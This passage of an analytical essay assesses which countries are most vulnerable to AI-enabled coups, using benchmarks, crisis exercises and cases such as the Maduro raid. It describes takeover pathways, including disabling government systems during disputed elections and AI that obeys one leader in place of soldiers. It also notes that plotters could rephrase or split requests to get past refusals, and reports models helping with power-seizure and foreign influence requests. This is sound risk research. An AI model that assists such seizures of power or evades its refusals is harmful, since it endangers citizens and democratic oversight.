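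The main problem for the 2022 plotters was that the army and air force commanders refused to join, and a working hacking tool would not have solved it. The risk in Brazil is greater if the plotter is a president who can give orders to the platforms as well as to the troops. A president could also exploit weak safeguards more easily than a hacker could. The OECD notes that Brazil does not yet have instruments to make AI tools in public decisions transparent, and that oversight is limited.

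The United States scores well on government effectiveness and has a professional army that has never staged a successful coup. Its administration is very digital but decentralised. States and counties run elections separately, and states administer many benefits, so no single attack could stop everything at once. It therefore looks safer than Brazil on most of the characteristics callumzc lists, but not on polarisation.

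The table doesn't capture the danger Forethought describes, because no row measures how many soldiers and officials a government has replaced with AI, or whom the AI obeys. The indices could stay the same for years while a country became much more vulnerable in this way. They would be even less useful for China, which has a government effectiveness score of 0.68 and is 41st in the UN ranking. Neither number shows whether one leader could use loyal AI against the rest of the ruling party.

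The LSE students' model missed the riots in the capitals of Brazil and the United States, so low risk scores for those countries would not be very reassuring, particularly about self-coups, even without AI.

### When the mid-tier suggestion holds

Failed states almost certainly face a greater total risk of coups than modernised mid-tier democracies, despite the suggestion that the democracies are more at risk. Conventional coups happen much more often in poor and unstable countries, and AI would have to change a great deal before that stopped being true.

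AI would probably increase the risk of a coup proportionally more in a modernised democracy than in a failed state, because a small risk is easier to multiply. A 50% chance of success can at most double, while a 20% chance can rise fivefold. AI could also lead people in a democracy to consider plots that nobody would otherwise have tried. The claim would be wrong only if AI were almost useless to plotters in democracies, or if it helped plotters everywhere by about the same factor.

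Added risk is the most difficult case, and probably the closest to what callumzc meant. AI adds more risk in the democracy only if it makes a large difference there and a small one in the failed state. There are reasons to doubt both. Recent outages of government systems have not helped anyone seize power, so it is unclear that better hacking would greatly raise the success rate of coups in a democracy. A foreign sponsor could give officers in a failed state the tools and the people to operate them.

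The suggestion also assumes that attackers get better AI before defenders have repaired their systems. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* predicts that governments will increasingly treat access to frontier models as a matter of sovereignty, since a state that needs an American company's permission to defend its own systems is not fully sovereign over them. Anthropic has since widened access, which helps digitised democracies more than failed states because the democracies have more systems to repair. Many of these democracies would still be exposed if repairs were slow.

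The sociologist Helmut Anheier gives a different answer about which countries are most at risk. Democracy News Alliance's *Global governance report highlights future shock risks as democratic accountability slips* (2026) quotes him on the Berggruen Governance Index, which covers 145 countries. He said the poorest states with the lowest capacity are the most exposed to future crises, including the impact of AI, and the least able to respond. This is plausible for shocks in general, but it does not settle which states are most vulnerable to a coup, because a country can suffer badly from an epidemic or AI-written scams without becoming an easier place to stage one.

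His index also has a group of "capacity-constrained states", mostly middle-income countries with struggling democracies. Their capacity tends to lag behind the public goods they provide, and Anheier thinks they could enter a cycle that erodes their institutions. Across all 145 countries, the average score for public goods rose from 58 to 69 between 2000 and 2023, while the average for state capacity rose only from 48 to 49. If many of the new services are digital, middle-income governments may have acquired more systems to defend without becoming much better at defending them. In Tunisia, which is in this group, the danger came from the president, who suspended parliament in 2021 without using AI.

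The case for the mid-tier suggestion is strongest for self-coups of that kind, because AI might improve a president's chances more than those of outside hackers, especially where one office controls the shared digital platforms.

Which countries AI puts most at risk could also change as the technology improves. As long as AI mainly helps with hacking and propaganda, it may increase the risk of a coup more in a country like Brazil than in one like the United States, because Brazil has less capacity and less access to the best defensive tools. If armies begin to replace soldiers with machines, the increase could become larger in the United States, which is likely to automate earlier. A poor state that bought such machines for its presidential guard could then be highly exposed too, even if most of its government still used paper records.

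## What counts as evidence before any AI-enabled coup has occurred

As of autumn 2026, nobody had publicly documented a coup that depended on AI. Any comparison of vulnerable states therefore relies on indirect evidence, and much of the disagreement about these states is about how far to trust it. Commentators have already used the word "coup" for events that involved AI, so it also matters which events would count as an AI-enabled coup.

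### A coding rule

An event counts as an AI-enabled coup if it is a coup or self-coup that would have failed, or that nobody would have attempted, without the work done by AI.

The second test should compare the plot with what the same plotters could have done using people and ordinary software. A colonel who asks a chatbot to draft his decree could have asked a lawyer, but one who uses AI to break into thirty systems in one night would otherwise have needed dozens of skilled people, any of whom might have revealed the plot.

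Even a well-informed coder can rarely give a plain yes or no. Suppose AI raises a plot's chance of success from 20% to 50%. Out of 100 such plots, 50 succeed, and 20 of those would have succeeded anyway, so 60% of the successes depended on AI. If *p*₀ is the chance without AI and *p*₁ the chance with it, the share is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁,

assuming that AI never ruins a plot that would otherwise have worked. A sensible threshold is "more likely than not", which means AI must have more than doubled the chance of success.

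This threshold favours some views over others. In the hypothetical failed state from the previous comparison, AI raised the coup success rate from 50% to 55%, so only one in eleven successful coups would have depended on it. Even if officers there used AI in every coup, the official count of AI-enabled coups might stay at zero.

Coders also need to know what the plotters asked AI to do, and the developer may be the only outsider with a record of it. In *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT*, Lyngaas (2026) reports that a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT like a diary, and that OpenAI's investigators matched his entries with real events, including a false rumour that a dissident had died. He also asked for a plan to discredit Japan's incoming prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, which ChatGPT refused to provide. Hashtags attacking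 her appeared on a Japanese artists' forum anyway, so if the same operation was behind them, it did not need ChatGPT's help.

Plotters who ran an open-weight model on their own computers would leave no such records with a developer. When evidence is missing, researchers coding a case should write "undetermined" rather than "no". Otherwise they would count hidden uses of AI as cases without AI, and their data would understate the risk.

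Self-coups can also be hard to date. Davidson told Filan that a takeover by a head of state is usually less of a single event than a military coup, and that observers may only decide at some point along the way that the old legal order has gone. A dataset could date a self-coup from the first clearly illegal act that removed a check on the leader, such as closing the legislature or defying a final court ruling. Gradual changes before that date would count as backsliding.

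The rule excludes the best-known event that a commentator has called an AI coup. In *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, Salvaggio (2025) applied the term to the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's team, which was cutting American federal agencies and planned to use AI across them. He argued that the team was bypassing Congress's control of the budget. Whether that amounted to an illegal seizure of power is disputed, and the "cubicle by cubicle" process he described is closer to backsliding. The case would also fail the second test because, by his account, AI mainly provided an excuse for removing officials, while young engineers took control of the computer systems.

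### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed sites in Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, who then faced criminal charges in New York. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in the operation and that AI helped with targeting. The Axios report *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid* cites two sources who also said the military had used Claude.

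Nobody has said publicly what Claude did. Anthropic said it could not comment on specific operations, and the Department of War declined to comment, according to Fox News' *US troops blasted through steel doors 'like it was like papier-mache'*. A source told Fox News that Anthropic could see both classified and unclassified use and was confident that all of it followed the company's policy. A California court later found that Anthropic could not directly see what the department did with Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the source's account. If the court was right, the developer's records would provide little evidence about a coup that used a military version of a model.

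The raid fails the first test because a foreign army removed Maduro. It might pass if Venezuelan officials turned out to have arranged his capture to replace him, but it would still have to pass the second test.

The U.S. raid in Venezuela would probably have succeeded without Claude. The United States used more than 150 aircraft, including stealth fighters and bombers (Kinnard and Price, 2026, *More than 150 U.S. military aircraft were used in the operation*). In December 1989 it invaded Panama and captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega, within two weeks, without anything like Claude. That invasion took a much larger ground force, so AI may have made the Venezuelan raid quicker or safer. But there is no public evidence that a force with such a military advantage would have failed without AI.

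The raid might still qualify if AI had persuaded President Trump to order it. Truthout's *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion of Venezuela* (2026) relays a report in Time that Trump spent hours in December 2025 asking questions of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company. One answer was that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate Maduro's fall, according to an official who was present. But Trump was already planning the capture when he asked, and American forces were already attacking boats that they said carried drugs. The answer may have encouraged him, but nobody has shown that he would have called off the raid without it.

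AI also generated false images of the raid. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, identified five fabricated photos and two manipulated videos, according to IO+'s *The Venezuela crisis proves* (2026). The images confused millions of people, but the raid would have gone ahead without them.

### What zero events can show

If AI-enabled coups have a constant yearly rate *r* in each country, the chance of seeing none in *n* country-years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. Setting this to 5% gives

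*rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

When no events have occurred in *n* trials, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on the true rate. If the rate were higher than that, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no events.

For 195 states over three years, *n* is 585 and the bound is about 0.5% a year. This is informative because the average state has faced about a 4% yearly chance of a conventional coup attempt. For 40 mid-tier democracies over the same period, *n* is only 120 and the bound is 2.5%. The invented democracy in the previous comparison had an attempt rate of 0.3%, so AI could have caused attempts at several times that rate without contradicting the record. For 20 failed states, the bound is 5%. Zero events therefore cannot show which of the two groups is more exposed. The bound for the 40 democracies would fall to 0.1% only after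 75 years without a case.

Even these bounds are too low, because they assume that plotters had the relevant AI for all three years. Claude Mythos Preview, which made the disruption pathway more plausible, appeared only in April 2026. Counting half a year instead of three years raises the bound to about 3% for all states and 15% for the democracies. Even half a year is generous, because few people had access to the model and a plot takes time to prepare. The robot armies and superhuman strategists in Forethought's scenarios do not exist yet, so the record contains no relevant country-years and sets no upper bound on the risk of coups that use them.

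The calculation also assumes that investigators would recognise every AI-enabled coup, and that the risk in each country is independent. If investigators would notice only half of these coups, the bounds double. The risks are not independent, because one new model could raise the risk in many countries at once.

How much the six months without an AI-enabled coup attempt should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how many attempts they expected. If they expected one a year worldwide, there was a 61% chance of seeing none in that time, so they have little reason to revise their estimate. They should lower it if they expected one a month, because the chance of seeing none was then about 0.25%.

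### Coups, failed plots and outages

With no AI-enabled coups to study, researchers have to use other kinds of evidence. From most to least useful, these are probably conventional coups, failed attempts, accidental outages, crisis exercises, tests of AI models and expert forecasts. The ranking depends on how much of a real coup each includes, particularly officers and officials choosing whom to obey.

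Conventional coups come first because there are hundreds of them and the people involved were risking their lives. They are the best evidence of how officers behave when they don't know who will win. But all of them needed human helpers, so a variable that predicted coups when plotters needed a battalion may predict them badly when plotters need only ten people and a data centre.

Failed attempts can show where a plot broke down. In South Korea and Brazil, courts collected detailed testimony about who refused or delayed, so researchers can ask whether an AI system could have done those people's jobs. But many of the witnesses had a reason to exaggerate their own resistance. Few cases are this well documented, and a failed plot that nobody prosecutes leaves much less evidence.

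Accidental outages are good evidence of how long government services take to recover and whether the public blames the government, because they happen in real political conditions and nobody chose the affected governments for their weakness. But no faction is waiting to exploit an accident, whereas an attacker could choose the date, attack the backups as well and tell officers that the government had fallen.

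### Crisis exercises

In a crisis exercise, officials act out their response to an invented emergency. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran the most relevant recent one in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and describe it in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). Each session had fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the government, for large-scale cyber attacks. In the second round, an open-weight model with similar abilities appeared, so the officials could no longer deal with the problem by pressuring one company.

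The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed a threshold in advance. They also had no baseline assessment of which systems were exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first, and they relied on whatever the developer chose to tell them. This supports the last step of the disruption pathway, in which defenders respond slowly and coordinate badly. It also suggests that capable states are less prepared than their government effectiveness scores imply.

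*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports a different weakness, uncertainty about who is behind an attack. In four runs of one scenario, participants played senior American security officials during a global cyber attack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. A leader planning a self-coup could exploit that uncertainty by attacking his own country's systems and blaming a foreign power, as in one of Forethought's scenarios.

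FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in an exercise at JATEC, a NATO–Ukraine training centre in Poland, NATO teams also coordinated less well than a real crisis would require. One observer said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Some participants joined remotely from other time zones, which made coordination harder, though this might well happen in a real crisis too.

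Most of these exercises involved rich countries. One exception, ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* (2026), comes from a middle-income country that builds no frontier AI. *Rehearsing the future*, a forum post, describes a small digital simulation of an election crisis, which is closer to the political side of the disruption pathway.

The main weakness of exercises is that players know they won't be shot for choosing the wrong side. The designers also decide in advance what the AI can do, so a successful attack in the scenario is not evidence that the attack would work in reality. The European and American exercises simulated an outside attack, and players did not have to decide which of two rival governments to obey.

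A better exercise would simulate the same coup attempt many times, giving the plotters AI in half the runs and only human staff in the others. Serving officers would play undecided commanders, who would see conflicting messages and have to choose a side before knowing the outcome. The officers would not fear for their lives, but the difference between the two sets of runs would be some evidence of how much AI contributed.

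### Tests of AI models

Model tests are more rigorous than exercises and easier to repeat, but they cover only the earlier stages of a coup. Neither AISI's cyber tests nor the persuasion experiments measure whether anyone would then obey a plotter.

Other tests measure models' willingness to help rather than their ability. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent requests for help with gaining or removing power to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to make somebody else lose power, and 23.6% of requests in which the user wanted to take somebody else's power.

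The models refused 13.8% of requests for help taking power from an individual and 41.3% of requests for help taking it from a whole society. The higher rate for societies is mildly reassuring, but the models still gave at least some help with nearly three-fifths of those requests. Average refusal rates across all requests to shift power ranged from about 1% to 35% depending on the model, so a user whose request one model refused could often try another.

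The three-fifths figure may overstate how often models would help with a coup, because the requests involved no illegal or harmful means. A model that helps someone win an office lawfully may still refuse to help seize it. But the figure could also be too low, because Martorell and colleagues recorded only the first reply, and a determined plotter would rephrase the question or split it into harmless-looking parts. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and in a preliminary analysis of eight models, switching it on made refusals less common on average.

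*AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* warns that a model might refuse to assist a coup in Washington but assist one elsewhere. When Martorell and colleagues varied the nationalities of the user and the person who would lose power, the models protected Americans least. The differences were small, at most 1.7 percentage points in comparisons of users and targets on the American and Chinese sides. Average refusal rates also differed by no more than five points across eight languages, including Hindi and Swahili, though individual models varied more. So an ordinary model's refusals seem to extend to coups outside the United States. The test did not cover systems that a supplier has adapted for a foreign government.

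*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested whether models would help authoritarian states influence opinion abroad. It used material from more than 2,100 real operations and tried 17 models with four ways of wording the request. Most models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others complied but toned it down. A plotter could use the same kind of help at home, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether readers believe what a model writes or whether soldiers act on it.

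### Expert forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closest to a forecast on this subject. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts about the world's ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm that rates democracies, classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress was rapid, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would have become authoritarian by then.

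That forecast covers backsliding by any route. A country could be classified as authoritarian after a series of legal changes without a coup, and a failed coup might not change its classification. The eight countries include the United States and several other rich democracies, but no failed states and few countries resembling Brazil. The forecast therefore gives some support to concern about established democracies, but it does not show that they are more exposed than poorer ones.

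Expert forecasts rank last because experts base them on the same coups, outages and tests that everyone else can see, so adding a forecast partly counts that evidence twice. The experts' accuracy on this question will also remain unknown for years, and experts in AI don't necessarily know much about armies or constitutions.

### A fair test of a vulnerability index

Researchers could easily combine the four characteristics into a plausible index, but testing it would be hard. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, presents a pilot index for 27 countries. It scores five "drivers", including polarisation, economic inequality and state capacity, using 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 that describe democracy more generally. The scores run from 86.2 for Denmark, the least vulnerable country, to 28.6 for China.

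New Zealand ranks 10th if the index takes an ordinary average of the drivers but 19th if it uses a geometric average, which penalises a country more for one weak score. The top ten are all liberal democracies, partly because the index includes general indicators of democracy to make authoritarian states score worse. The pilot leaves out the replacement of officials by AI loyal to the executive, which Snell and colleagues plan to consider next. They tested whether different technical choices change the ranking, but a stable ranking could still be wrong about where coups happen.

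For a fair test, researchers would first commit publicly to the indicators, their weights, the formula for combining them and the coding rule. With 117 indicators and only 27 countries, anyone who could adjust the weights after seeing the results could reproduce almost any ranking. The index should also cover only coups and self-coups, and score each separately.

The next step would be to check the index against conventional coups. Researchers could set the weights using events before 2011 and then score every country in each later year, using only data available at the time. A simple measure of success is how often a country-year with a coup attempt scores higher than one without. Guessing would get this right half the time. The index should also do better than a simpler one that uses only recent coups and military influence in government, because otherwise its added complexity isn't justified.

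Infrastructure concentration should not help much at this stage, because hardly any past coup depended on hacking, so it needs a separate check against digital disruption. Before looking at the outcomes, researchers would use the index to predict how many services each country would lose in a fire or attack of a given size, how long recovery would take, and whether leaders could still reach their commanders and the public. Uneven reporting would bias this test, since a day-long failure of an online tax system makes the news in South Korea but may go unrecorded in a country with few reporters and fewer online taxpayers. Comparing countries hit by the same software failure or worm would reduce this bias.

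An index could pass both checks and still fail to identify which states are vulnerable to an AI-enabled coup. The coup data can show whether disloyal armies and political instability lead to coups, and the outage data can show whether concentrated systems are fragile. Neither can show whether an outage lets a disloyal army carry out a successful coup, which is the central claim of the disruption pathway.

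Only new AI-enabled coups could test the index directly, and they would be rare. If 40 modernised democracies each had a 0.24% yearly chance of a successful one, there would be about one every ten years. Researchers could test the index sooner against more common events, such as prosecuted plots or documented orders to use troops against a legislature. But countries with honest prosecutors would appear more vulnerable than countries where nobody investigates, so the index would need to adjust for how likely a plot is to be discovered.

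### Observations that would separate the four views

The four views about which states are most exposed make different predictions, although some will take a long time to check.

| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Modernised mid-tier democracies are most exposed | During a disputed election, a faction disables government systems and officers or officials then obey it | Open models as capable as Mythos circulate for years, but outages during disputed elections never help a faction to win obedience |
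| Developing countries are most exposed | Investigators show that a foreign supplier's AI did decisive work for a local faction where courts were weak | Weak states import AI widely, but plotters there still depend on troops and gain little from it |
| Countries building frontier AI are most exposed | American or Chinese officials refuse an illegal order and AI systems carry it out instead | A leader of such a country sends automated forces against a lawful institution and the systems refuse |
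| AI changes little or protects rulers | Models built on older coups forecast just as well after armies and governments adopt AI | A state that those models rate among the safest has a coup that depended on AI |

A single documented order might be enough to support the third view, even before any coup succeeds. The evidence for or against the first two views consists mostly of events not happening, so by the rule of three, many country-years would have to pass before it became strong. Testing the fourth view would also take a long time. Coup forecasts were never very precise, so it would take a long series of new events to show that they had stayed as accurate as before.

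One AI-enabled coup would not settle the matter either. Suppose the first view implies a 50% chance that the first such coup happens in a modernised mid-tier democracy, and the second view implies a 20% chance. Someone who thought the two views equally likely and then saw a coup in such a country should become about 71% confident in the first view. If a foreign company had run the AI for the plotters, that confidence should fall somewhat, because this method fits the second view.
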